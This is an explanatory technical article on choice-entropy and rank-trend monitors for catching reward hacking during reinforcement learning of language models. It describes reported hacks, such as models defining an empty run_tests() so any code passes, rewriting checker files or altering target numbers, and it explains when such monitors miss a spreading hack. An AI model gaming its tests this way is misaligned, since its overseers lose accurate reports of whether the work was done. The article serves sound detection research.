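# Entropy and rank-trend monitors for detecting reward hacking during reinforcement learning

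## What is reward hacking, and why watch how varied a model's choices are?

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training reward without doing what the designers meant it to measure. It is a well-known problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task and a language model that writes long explanations because the scoring model associates length with quality. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) compares reward hacking to lying about a birthday at a restaurant to get free cake.

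The two monitors described here are among several ways to look for reward hacking while a model is still in training. They track which options the model picks and how that mix changes from one training step to the next, without using its scores.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a language model in a loop. In each training step, a program samples answers from the model, a scoring rule gives each answer a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The next step repeats this with the adjusted model. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Each training step shifts those probabilities a little.

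Much recent work uses a version of the loop called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update then makes the model more like the answers marked correct and less like the rest, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it in plain terms.

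This procedure ignores why an answer scored well, which matters because the score is almost never what the designers care about. For example, they may want code that works, but they can only compute whether it passes some tests. The computable score is the proxy reward, and the result they want is the true objective. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the proxy gap as the difference between the two for a given answer. They say that reward hacking occurs when optimisation systematically moves probability onto answers that maximise the proxy while making the true objective worse. On their account, the proxy and the true objective agree well enough early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual answers, where they no longer agree.

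The true objective is usually hard to measure, so researchers can't easily track how far the proxy reward diverges from it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment where they could measure both. The model gets an arithmetic puzzle in one file and a checking function in another, and can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the checking function returns True. The true reward is 1 if the model's expression reaches the target number using each source number exactly once. An answer with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a hack. They kept the true reward out of training and used it only for monitoring.

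### A model that writes its own tests

The running example of a hack comes from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which trained small language models on LeetCode programming problems. The prompt names `run_tests()` as the function that will evaluate the solution but doesn't include its code. The loophole is that the environment will run a `run_tests()` that the model defines itself. A version with an empty body would pass any program.

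In this environment, code earns half a point for compiling and three more points for passing either the real tests or the model's own. An honest solution and a successful overwrite therefore both earn 3.5 points.

Suppose a model trained with GRPO on these rewards gives sixteen answers to a hard problem. Fifteen compile but fail, earning 0.5 each, and the last overwrites the test function and earns 3.5. The group average is about 0.69. The hack's reward is nearly four standard deviations above that average, while each failure's is only about a quarter of a standard deviation below it, so the update pushes the model strongly towards the hack. The calculation would be the same if the sixteenth answer were a real solution, because that would also earn 3.5.

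This is why the reward curve (the average reward at each training step) cannot reveal the hack. It rises whether the model learns to program or to overwrite the tests. In the Countdown-Code runs where the model hacked, the proxy reward climbed while the true reward collapsed, so someone who saw only the proxy reward would have thought training was going well.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* repeats the standard advice to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. This is good advice where such metrics exist. Deng and colleagues could follow it because they had a full set of real tests for each problem, which let them label every answer as correct, a hack or neither. But a team that could easily compute the true objective at every step would have little reason to train on a proxy. Khalifa and colleagues point out that measuring the true reward in large production environments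 takes substantial resources and judgement.

### Why notice early?

When a hack earns reward, the training update makes it more likely, so the next batch contains more examples of it for the following update to reinforce. Honest solutions compete with the hack, but there may be few of them on hard problems. Deng and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for why hacking took over earlier when they ordered the problems from easy to hard than it did under many other orderings.

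Some models learn to hack much more readily than others. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Only two learned to hack, and the others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then gave the models that hadn't hacked preliminary training on about 15,600 worked examples, of which roughly 1.2 percent happened to contain hacks, and repeated the experiment. This time, two of the models went from a hacking rate near zero to a peak between 80 and 90 percent. Honest performance fell as hacking rose, and some models stopped producing correct solutions that they had produced before, so hacking replaced a working skill instead of adding to it.

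The same thing happens outside small testbeds. While OpenAI was training a frontier reasoning model, the model discovered two hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments. Staff noticed each one and patched the bugs by hand, after which the hacking rate fell. A patch closes the loophole for later training steps, but it doesn't undo the steps that already reinforced the hack. To undo those, a team has to return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the training, so the sooner someone notices the hack, the less training there is to redo.

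### Counting choices

If one option earns more reward than it should, training makes the model more likely to choose it. Both monitors measure this shift, which requires labeling the options but not knowing the true objective. In the running example, it is enough to record whether each answer defines its own `run_tests()`. A few lines of code can check that, and nobody has to decide whether the solution works.

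Some direct evidence suggests that hacks do concentrate in this way. When Khalifa and colleagues sorted the hacks of two models by method, each model had settled on one. The larger model, which had seen hacks in its preliminary training, rewrote the checking file in almost every case. The smaller one, which found its hack through reinforcement learning alone, left the checking file alone and always changed the target number to something it could reach. They also infer a collapse onto a single response from how the larger model's hacking rate varied with sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. This is weaker evidence than the breakdown by method, because the rate was 96 percent when the model always gave its most likely answer and 85 percent under ordinary sampling, which suggests that other responses kept some probability.

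The first monitor tracks choice entropy. It uses a list of labelled options fixed in advance, such as which file an answer edits or which tool an agent calls, and records at each step how often the model picks each one. The Shannon entropy of those frequencies is highest when the model uses all the options equally often and zero when it always uses the same one. The monitor raises an alarm when the entropy falls too far or too fast. The people running it don't need to know which option is the hack, only that the hack would be on the list. Most training software already logs a related quantity, token entropy, which averages the model's uncertainty over each next word or word fragment. The two can move differently, and much of the published evidence concerns token entropy.

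The second is a rank-trend monitor, which tests whether the frequency of one named behaviour, such as "the answer defines its own test function", rises steadily over training. It counts how often a later step shows more of the behaviour than an earlier one, and raises an alarm if this happens much more consistently than chance would allow. It ignores the size of each rise, so one unusual step cannot set it off. Somebody has to name the behaviour beforehand, but the monitor can then respond while the behaviour is still rare. Entropy is least helpful at that stage, because a rare option that becomes more common makes the model's choices more varied at first.

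Because of how the update works, training shifts probability toward whatever is rewarded. Experiments are needed to show whether this shift appears early and clearly enough to be worth acting on. Few exist so far, and most are in preprints from 2026.

### Alarms, onsets and seeds

To judge a monitor, we need to compare its alarm, the step at which its rule fires, with onset, the step at which hacking begins. Onset depends on the threshold chosen. Deng and colleagues put it at the first step where at least half of the sampled answers hack, but a stricter team might choose 5 percent. This choice can determine whether an alarm counts as early or late. Suppose hacking passes 5 percent at step 60 and 50 percent at step 90, and the alarm comes at step 70. The alarm is twenty steps early under the 50 percent threshold but ten steps late under the 5 percent threshold.

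Lead time is the number of training steps between an alarm and the harm it warns of. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes an alarm rule that combines falling entropy with two other signals. On three runs not used to set the rule, it fired 73, 53 and 13 steps before the agents' performance collapsed permanently. Whether 13 steps is enough depends on how often someone checks the logs.

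A monitor can raise a false alarm, which is an alarm in a run that is neither hacking nor collapsing, or miss a hack, which means the alarm never fires in a hacking run. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed hacks but increases false alarms. False alarms matter because most of the runs a monitor checks may have nothing to detect. In the first Countdown-Code experiment, six of the eight models never learned to hack.

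The last term is the seed, the number that fixes a run's random draws. Two runs that differ only in seed can start hacking at quite different times, as Deng and colleagues found when they repeated their runs. Suppose that one answer in a thousand overwrites the tests and each step samples 256 answers. Then fewer than one step in four will contain the hack, and the update can reinforce it only in those steps. One run may first sample it at step 2 and another at step 15. Success in one run is therefore weak evidence that an alarm works, and a serious test needs several seeds.

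### Honest learning narrows too

The main difficulty for both monitors is that a model also narrows its choices when it learns its task properly. GRPO moves probability onto whatever scores well, including real solutions. A model that has learned to solve a type of problem stops trying approaches that fail, and its entropy falls. A good habit can also rise as steadily as a bad one, so a rank-trend monitor is only as informative as the behaviour someone chose to track.

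Entropy also falls regularly in ordinary training, without reward hacking. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that performance goes up as policy entropy goes down. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a growing body of work in which entropy drops substantially during training and ends up very low, even though the same training improves reasoning. The drop can still be harmful when there is no hacking. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), early gains in accuracy use up entropy, and accuracy stops improving once the entropy is gone. Low entropy may therefore accompany reward hacking, a model that has stopped exploring, or successful training.

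*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* shows that this would have set off an alarm based on entropy alone in a run that was succeeding. The alarm would also have gone off in another run, where entropy reached its lowest point right before performance jumped from 28 to 59 percent, and a team that trusted it would have stopped that run before the improvement.

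## How is a monitor of choice entropy built?

To build a monitor of choice entropy, a team picks a decision with a fixed set of options, labels each sampled answer with its option, counts the labels, computes the entropy of the counts and compares it with a baseline. Small differences in how the team carries out these steps can change whether the measured entropy rises or falls.

No one appears to have published a test of this exact monitor as an alarm for reward hacking in language models. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) describes the closest procedure, which labels the events in an agent's log, counts them and computes their entropy in bits. Arigbabu tried it on synthetic logs and six real runs, but not on a model in training. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) does study reinforcement learning and sorts a model's answers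 by solution method, but its alarm uses a different index and warns of collapsing accuracy, not hacking. The case for choice entropy therefore rests mostly on mathematics and related experiments.

### Choosing a decision and labelling it

The list of options should be closed, so that every answer falls under exactly one entry. The options might be the tools an agent can call first, the letters in a multiple-choice test, or a few topics or strategies. An "other" entry keeps the list complete when the model does something unexpected.

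The monitor should count one decision per answer, and the same one each time, such as the first tool called. One of Arigbabu's test agents wrote study plans in five steps, always in the same order, and each step had its own label. The five labels were equally common in the log, so the entropy of the actions was 2.32 bits, the maximum for five labels. The entropy of whole sequences of steps was zero, because the sequence never changed. A monitor that mixes events from different points in a run can therefore show high entropy for an agent that always follows the same procedure.

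The labels should also depend only on what the answer contains. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), which studies the same `run_tests()` loophole as the running example, sorts answers into five classes by whether they overwrite the test function and whether the solution works. These classes form a closed list, but assigning them requires the real tests, which the monitor is supposed to do without. The paper also lists ways its models disabled the tests, including using a bare `return`, printing the test values instead of checking them, and checking only the elementary cases in the problem statement. Code can recognise several of these, so a monitor could use them as options alongside "leaves the test function alone".

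Other decisions need a language model to do the labelling. Huang and colleagues used one to sort correct maths solutions by method. *BODHI* (2026), which studies how widely models explore different lines of reasoning, sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 partial solutions and used a language model to group them by meaning. Each measurement therefore needs 25,600 continuations, which would take a lot of compute to repeat throughout training. If the labelling model also forms new groups each time instead of using a fixed list, a change in how it groups answers can look like a change in the model being trained.

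The easiest answers to label are those that training already produces. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that these are also the right ones to label when the claim is about what a policy learns to produce. Its experiments reward a model for speeding up slow programs, and the concern was that the model would settle on a single degenerate answer, a collapse that is directly visible in the training samples.

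### From counts to bits

Let *p*ᵢ be the share of answers that took option *i*. The Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

If the model takes an option with probability *p*, −log₂ *p* measures how surprising that option is. It is 1 bit for an option taken half the time and 2 bits for one taken a quarter of the time. Entropy is the average surprise over all the answers, so an option the model never took contributes zero. With K options, the maximum entropy is log₂ K.

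Suppose an agent stuck on a programming task can search the documentation, run its code, reread the problem or ask for a hint, but the hint tool accidentally leaks the expected answer. The agent can then earn reward without programming by asking for a hint, so training makes it ask more often.

| Share asking for a hint | Share of each other option | Entropy (bits) | Entropy ÷ log₂ 4 | Effective number of options |
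|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 55% | 15% | 1.71 | 0.85 | 3.3 |
| 85% | 5% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 1.8 |
| 97% | 1% | 0.24 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

In the third row, the hinted option contributes 0.85 × 0.234 = 0.199 bits and each of the other three options contributes 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.216 bits, for a total entropy of 0.85 bits.

The last column, 2 to the power H, is the number of equally popular options that would have the same entropy. It is often easier to read than bits. An agent that chooses hints 85 percent of the time has four options, but its choices vary about as much as if it split them evenly between slightly fewer than two.

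Entropy falls slowly at first when the options start out equally likely. Between the first two rows, the share of hints more than doubles, but entropy drops by only 0.29 bits. It drops by another 0.86 bits over the next thirty percentage points. An alarm set at half the maximum entropy would not go off until hints made up about four fifths of the choices.

Dividing by log₂ K puts tasks with different numbers of options on a common scale from 0 to 1. An entropy of 1 bit, for example, is the maximum for two options but only half the maximum for four. The drawback is that the result depends on how many options are listed. If the team added four tools that the agent never used, the normalised value in the third row would drop from 0.42 to 0.28 without any change in behaviour, so the list has to stay the same throughout the run.

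Entropy also doesn't show which option the model favours. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent that answers visual questions initially had a tool-use ratio of about 20 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this to 2 percent. When the researchers added a reward for calling tools, the ratio rose to 100 percent, with only marginal gains in accuracy. If we read the ratio as the share of answers that use a tool, the entropy of "uses a tool or not" starts at 0.72 bits and falls close to zero for both of these opposite behaviours. A log of entropy should therefore include the share of each option.

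One option can even replace another while entropy rises. *Echo Chamber* (2025) labelled the solutions of small language models by which training dataset they resembled. In one run, 62 percent of the model's solutions began in one style and 28 percent in another, and the second style became dominant within the first pass through the data. If the remaining 10 percent form a third label, entropy starts at 1.27 bits. It would have risen to about 1.37 bits as the two styles became equally common, then fallen as the second became dominant.

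### Sampling error and the length of the window

The monitor has no access to the model's true probabilities, so it puts the observed shares into the formula. This "plug-in estimate" is too low on average, because chance makes some options look more common than they are and others rarer, and the extra unevenness reduces the entropy. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the average shortfall as about (K − 1)/(2n) nats for K options and a sample of n answers. (A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.) With four options and 64 answers, the shortfall is 0.023 nats, or 0.03 bits. This is tiny compared with the changes in the table, but it grows to 0.14 bits with 16 answers.

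The standard remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds the shortfall back. When K, the number of options the model uses, is unknown, the usual substitute is the number that appear in the sample, as *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) explains. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) applied this version to samples of only five answers, where the correction can reach 0.4 nats. It found that the correction changes each estimate but doesn't change the difference between two estimates unless they have different numbers of distinct answers. A monitor is used to detect differences, so keeping the sample size constant matters more than correcting each estimate.

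No correction makes up for having too many options relative to the sample size. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) reports that the plug-in estimate becomes reliable only when the sample is much larger than the number of options, and that the Miller–Madow version also fails if the sample grows only in proportion to that number. With 64 answers, a monitor can reasonably estimate entropy over four tools but not over several hundred topics.

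With few options, random scatter is a bigger problem than bias. For the mix in the second row of the table, the entropy estimate from 64 independent answers has a standard deviation of about 0.12 bits, four times the bias, so a drop of 0.1 bits from one step to the next is weak evidence of a real change. The real scatter may be larger, because the answers in a GRPO batch come in groups. If the batch has 16 answers to each of four questions, and the question largely determines which tool the agent picks, the 64 answers give little more information about the overall mix than one answer to each question would.

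Pooling the counts over a window of several steps reduces the scatter. In the same example, the standard deviation falls to 0.05 bits with a five-step window and 0.03 with a twenty-step window. Pooling also delays detection, because the window still contains answers from before the change. Suppose the agent jumps from the first row of the table to the last between two steps, and the alarm fires when entropy falls below 1 bit. A five-step window triggers the alarm after four steps, and a twenty-step window after sixteen. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* reports that its shortest warning came 13 steps before the collapse, so the twenty-step window would be too slow in that case.

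*Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorted a model's responses into output modes and found that one of them, marked by the word "Wait", disappeared between steps 20 and 40. At step 40, a twenty-step window would still average over the whole transition.

Pooling can also hide a collapse. If the model always picks option A in the first half of the window and always picks B in the second half, the entropy of every step is zero, but the pooled counts give 1 bit. Averaging the entropies of the individual steps avoids this, but each step's estimate is more biased because it uses fewer samples. Logging both measures adds little overhead.

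### Comparing with a baseline

A reading of 0.85 bits may be normal for one task and alarming for another, so the monitor needs a reference value. Huang and colleagues calibrated their index on models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. *Entropy collapse*, the documentation for a token-entropy monitoring tool, describes a baseline from early, healthy training steps instead.

Both approaches assume that the starting point is free of the hack. This may be false for models already exposed to hacks in preliminary training, as some of Khalifa and colleagues' models were. The baseline should use the same sampling temperature, number of answers and kinds of prompt as the later readings, since changing any of these can itself change the entropy. How far below the baseline to set the alarm depends on how much honest runs vary.

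### Other quantities with the same name

Researchers use "entropy" for several measurements of a policy. In *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Taricco (2026) lists the entropy of actions, trajectories, visited states and tokens, among others, and warns that these measures are mathematically related but not interchangeable.

Token entropy is the measure most likely to be confused with choice entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) computes it from the model's probabilities for every possible next token at each position in an answer, then averages over the sampled answers. Its typical values are on a different scale from those of choice entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a training run in which a search agent's token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. If the choice entropy over four tools had either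 value, it would mean the agent almost always picked the same tool.

An important choice can change with little effect on average token entropy. Suppose that a 300-token answer contains one token that names the tool, and that the model goes from picking evenly among four tools to always picking the same one. Choice entropy falls from 2 bits to zero. If nothing else changes, average token entropy falls by only 2/300 of a bit, or less than 0.005 nats, which is about 2.5 percent of the search agent's starting level. Token entropy can also fall while choice entropy stays the same, as when a model standardises its wording but chooses among tools as before.

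*Diversity Over Frequency* provides some evidence that token entropy and choice entropy can move separately in practice. In one run, the training objective included a bonus for high token entropy, yet tool use fell from about 20 percent to 3 percent. Although its choice of tools narrowed, this agent had the best accuracy of the variants compared.

The entropy of a trajectory covers the whole sequence of choices in a run, so small changes at each step add up. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents over 75 or more rounds of tool use, where an early decision can determine which sources the agent ever looks at. If the entropy at each of 75 rounds, given everything before it, fell by 0.1 bits, the trajectory's entropy would fall by 7.5 bits, and the effective number of different paths would shrink by a factor of about 180.

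State-visitation entropy measures how varied the situations an agent encounters are, which depends on the environment as well as the agent's decisions. *BODHI* counted how often models visited each point of a maze over a thousand attempts, and such counts could be used to calculate this entropy. Reward entropy measures how varied the scores are. In the LeetCode example, it would be zero whether every answer solved the problem or every answer overwrote the tests, because both earn 3.5 points.

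### One prompt or many

With a fixed list of options, a team can still compute choice entropy in two ways. It can compute the entropy of each prompt's answers and average the results, or pool the answers to all prompts and compute it once. GRPO samples several answers to every prompt, so one batch is enough to compute both.

Suppose half of the prompts are sums and half ask for facts, and the agent can use a calculator or a search engine. One agent uses the calculator for every sum and the search engine for every fact. Its entropy within each prompt is zero, but its pooled entropy is 1 bit because it uses both tools equally often overall. A second agent picks a tool by tossing a coin, so its within-prompt and pooled entropy are both 1 bit. Good training should turn the second agent into the first, which would reduce within-prompt entropy from 1 bit to zero but leave pooled entropy at 1 bit.

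The difference between the two numbers has a meaning of its own. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, use a standard identity for it:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Z is the model's output and X is the prompt. H(Z) is the pooled entropy, H(Z | X) is the average entropy within a prompt, and I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much the output depends on the prompt. The identity gives 1 = 1 + 0 for the agent that matches tools to prompts and 1 = 0 + 1 for the coin-tosser. Wang and colleagues apply the identity to written reasoning rather than labelled choices, and use it to define template collapse, in which a model's reasoning stays varied but no longer depends on the prompt.

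Entropy pooled across prompts can reveal a hack that entropy within a prompt cannot. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained on science questions earned reward when its answer matched the majority of its own answers to the same question. By step 846, it was giving 0 as the final answer to two unrelated problems, even though its written reasoning contained the correct result for each. All of its answers to a question agreed, so the entropy within a prompt was zero, as it would be for a model that reliably answered correctly. The pooled entropy can distinguish these two models because correct answers to different questions usually differ.

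A weakness of pooled entropy is that it changes with the mix of prompts. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on two types of problem in proportions of 50–50, 75–25 and 90–10. After training, the share of each reasoning pattern closely matched the share of the problems it suited. The pooled entropy of those proportions is 1.00, 0.81 and 0.47 bits. Changing the mix from 50–50 to 90–10 partway through a run could therefore roughly halve pooled entropy, even if the model responded to each prompt as before. Measuring entropy on a fixed set of prompts prevents this but requires some extra sampling.

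The gap between the two entropies is also harder to estimate than either one. With 16 answers to each of 64 prompts and four options, the within-prompt estimate is about 0.14 bits too low on average, while the pooled estimate is almost exact. Even if the model ignores the prompt, the gap will therefore average about 0.13 bits, which looks like dependence on the prompt. Correcting for this works only when there are enough answers per prompt. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), which estimates mutual information in a different setting, found that the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.11 bits where data were plentiful but 3.7 bits where they were sparse. In the sparse case it also produced negative estimates, which are impossible. A simple check is to shuffle the labels among the prompts and measure the gap that remains.

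### How the categories decide the result

The oldest warning about categories in this area comes from a 2009 robotics course project, published with light edits as *Does Learning Imply a Decrease in the Entropy of Behavior?* (Smaldino, 2018). A simulated robot learned to move around a small arena, earning points mainly by driving forward. Smaldino ran the robot's policy from each of eight stages of learning for 200 moves, without further learning, and computed the entropy of the rewards. Because the rewards could take any value in a range, he first had to sort them into bins.

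With two bins, for "no reward" and "some reward", entropy fell as the robot learned to earn more. With eleven bins, each about one point wide, entropy for the same moves rose sharply from the fifth stage onwards, because the robot had begun to make longer forward moves, which landed in high-value bins that had been empty. This was a single learning trial with a very simple robot, but it shows that the choice of bins can reverse the trend.

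The same thing can happen with labels for a hack. Suppose that at first 90 percent of answers leave the test function alone and 10 percent overwrite it, split equally among three methods. Later, 90 percent overwrite it, still split equally among the three. With two labels, "overwrites" and "doesn't overwrite", entropy is 0.47 bits at both times, although it rises to 1 bit in between. With a separate label for each method, entropy rises from 0.63 to 1.90 bits, so an alarm for falling entropy doesn't go off as the hack spreads.

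If the model instead settles on one method, as two of Khalifa and colleagues' models did, the four-label entropy ends at 0.47 bits, only slightly below where it began. Keeping the original labels lets a team regroup them later, but if the team picks a grouping because its entropy falls in a known hacking run, it needs to test that grouping on other runs before relying on it.

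## When does training lower entropy, with and without hacking?

A training step lowers entropy when the options that earn the most reward are ones the model already favours, and raises it when they are ones the model rarely picks. A short derivation shows why and predicts how entropy changes as a hack becomes dominant.

### The covariance rule

Suppose a model picks among a fixed set of options. Option *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and reward *r*ᵢ, and r̄ is the average reward, weighted by how often the model picks each option. An option's advantage is its reward minus this average. In a simple model of training, each step multiplies every option's probability by the exponential of its advantage times a small constant, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Taricco derives this update as the best way to raise expected advantage while paying a penalty for moving away from the old policy. When the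 steps are small, each probability changes at the rate

d*p*ᵢ/dt = *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − r̄)

With natural logarithms, entropy is H = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ. Its rate of change is

dH/dt = −Σ (d*p*ᵢ/dt)(ln *p*ᵢ + 1)

The 1 drops out because the changes in the probabilities sum to zero. Substituting the first equation gives

dH/dt = −Σ *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − r̄) ln *p*ᵢ = −Cov(ln *p*, *r*)

Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which happens when more likely options tend to earn more reward. For example, if a model picks one of two options 80 percent of the time and only that option earns a reward of 1, entropy falls at 0.8 × 0.2 × ln 4 = 0.22 nats per unit of time. If only the other option earns the reward, entropy rises at the same rate. When all the options are equally likely, ln *p* is the same for each, so the covariance is zero. This is why entropy fell so slowly at first in the leaking hint tool example,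 which started with four equally common options.

Penalising an option also changes entropy, and the effect again depends on how common the option is. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) sorts changes in token probability into four cases, according to whether the token was likely or unlikely and whether its probability rose or fell. Entropy falls when a likely token becomes more likely or an unlikely one becomes less likely, and rises in the other two cases.

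The equation includes the options' probabilities and their training rewards, but not whether a reward is deserved. If a hack and a legitimate method start equally rare and earn the same reward, they produce the same entropy curve. Telling them apart requires the labels or a separate measurement of the true objective.

### A hack that starts at 1 percent

Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers use a hack, the other 99 percent use one honest method, and the hack always earns more. In the simple model, the odds of hacking grow by a constant factor at each step. The covariance stays negative until the hack becomes more common than the honest method, so entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit as the hack grows to 50 percent of answers, then falls as the hack grows further.

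Now suppose there are *m* honest methods, all equally common and equally rewarded. If the hack's share is *p*, each honest method has a share of (1 − *p*)/*m*. As the hack spreads, entropy rises until the hack is as common as each honest method, at *p* = 1/(*m* + 1), and then falls. With eight honest methods, entropy starts to fall when the hack's share passes about 11 percent.

The table assumes that the odds of hacking grow by about 10.5 percent per step, which adds 0.1 to their natural logarithm.

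| Step | Share of hacks | Entropy with one honest method (bits) | Entropy with eight honest methods (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.08 | 3.05 |
| 25 | 11% | 0.50 | 3.17 |
| 35 | 25% | 0.81 | 3.06 |
| 46 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 57 | 75% | 0.81 | 1.56 |
| 92 | 99% | 0.08 | 0.11 |

With one honest method, entropy doesn't drop below its starting value until more than 99 percent of answers use the hack. An alarm for entropy below that value would therefore go off only when almost every answer was a hack. An alarm for rising entropy would go off much earlier, but it would also go off whenever the model started trying a second honest method.

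With eight honest methods, entropy rises by only 0.12 bits before it starts to fall, and it is back at its starting value when the hack reaches about 26 percent. An alarm set 10 percent below the starting value would go off when the hack reached 41 percent, at about step 42. This is four steps before the hack reaches 50 percent, which is how Deng and colleagues defined onset. The entropy monitor therefore works best where honest behaviour is varied, but even there entropy rises at first. A rank-trend monitor of the hack itself avoids this problem.

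As long as the honest methods keep equal shares, the hack's share alone determines the entropy, so the turning points come at the same hack shares however fast the hack spreads. Their timing depends on the training rule. The ordinary policy gradient, the basic method for increasing expected reward, changes an option's logit (its score before normalisation) in proportion to both its probability and its advantage, so rare options grow more slowly. With one honest method and the same reward gap and learning rate, the hack takes about twelve times as long to go from 1 to 50 percent as in the simple model, and it spends almost nine tenths of that time below 10 percent. GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when few answers use the hack.

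Honest methods rarely stay equally common in real training. If training favours one of them while the hack is still rare, entropy may fall from the start. An alarm could then go off before the hack spreads, but honest learning would have caused the fall even without the hack.

### Evidence from language models

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented the covariance rule for language models in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, adapting part of the proof from an earlier online post. They showed that the change in entropy is approximately minus the covariance between an option's log-probability and the change in its logit. Replacing the logit change with the advantage gives the equation derived above. Their result is a first-order approximation, which is accurate for small updates. It also assumes that each option in each situation has its own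 parameter. A language model shares its parameters across situations, so the rule needed an experimental check.

For this check, they trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without clipping (a limit on update size, described below). They treated each whole answer as one option, calculated the covariance among the answers to each prompt, and averaged it over the batch. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, both large early in training and smaller later. The covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling.

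The covariance was higher on easy prompts, where the model's preferred answers were usually right, than on hard prompts, where they earned reward less reliably. This suggests that a monitor will show entropy falling faster on easy prompts even when there is no hacking.

*STARE* (2026) gives a related reason why GRPO tends to lower entropy. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The model samples likely tokens more often than unlikely ones, so most of the tokens that GRPO reinforces in a good answer were already likely. Reinforcing them lowers entropy more than reinforcing the few rare tokens raises it.

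Cui and colleagues also found that performance and entropy followed a simple curve:

R = −*a* exp(H) + *b*

R is accuracy on validation problems, H is token entropy, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and dataset. When entropy is measured in nats, exp(H) is the effective number of next tokens, so the formula means that accuracy rises linearly as that number falls. Accuracy reaches its maximum, *b* − *a*, when entropy is zero. A curve fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding.

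The experiments covered eleven base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73 percent of the drop in entropy and 76 percent of the performance gains came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. The researchers chose maths and coding tasks with checkable answers to avoid reward hacking, so these results mostly describe learning without hacking. A team using a similar recipe should expect token entropy to fall steeply early in a healthy run.

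The fit can't detect hacking by itself because R is measured performance on held-out problems, and the monitor is meant to work without that kind of independent measurement. Cui and colleagues also caution that the relation may not be universal, since studies with other models or with data from other policies found different entropy patterns.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested the covariance rule more directly in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on 8,000 maths problems, using six training methods for each size. One of the twelve runs failed. For the other eleven, they compared entropy at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model), which gave 44 changes. The covariance approximation got the direction right for 42 of them.

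Correctly predicting the direction of the changes is weak evidence if most of them were falls, since always guessing "fall" would also score well. The predicted sizes are more convincing, because a line fitted to the predicted and observed changes had a slope of 0.993 and the median relative error was 12.7 percent.

This calculation, though, explains the entropy change only after the fact, because it uses how much the logits changed between two checkpoints, which nobody knows until the second checkpoint exists. It shows that the rule describes how entropy changes in a shared network, but not that covariance gives advance warning. The test also used one model family, one subject and one seed, and it excluded the run that failed, in which accuracy on a maths benchmark dropped from 60.8 to 0.2 percent within 400 steps as the answers grew until they hit the length limit. None of the runs was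 a test of reward hacking.

In the same experiments, the level of token entropy was a poor guide to performance. One method, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model still solved 71.0 percent of the benchmark problems, compared with 71.8 percent under GRPO. Yu and colleagues also sorted correct solutions by strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, which is close to what a choice-entropy monitor would measure. The GTPO models kept about 84 and 86 percent of the starting number, even though they had lost nearly all of their token entropy.

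Average token entropy can also fall just because the checker accepts more answers. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in rejected answers than in accepted ones at all twelve final checkpoints they compared, although the difference could have been chance at two of them. If rejected answers average 0.4 nats and accepted ones 0.2, raising the pass rate from 30 to 80 percent lowers the overall average from 0.34 to 0.24 nats, with no change in either group's average. The study didn't test whether hacked answers also have low entropy. If they do, a spreading hack would lower the average in the same way as better maths.

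### How clipping moves entropy

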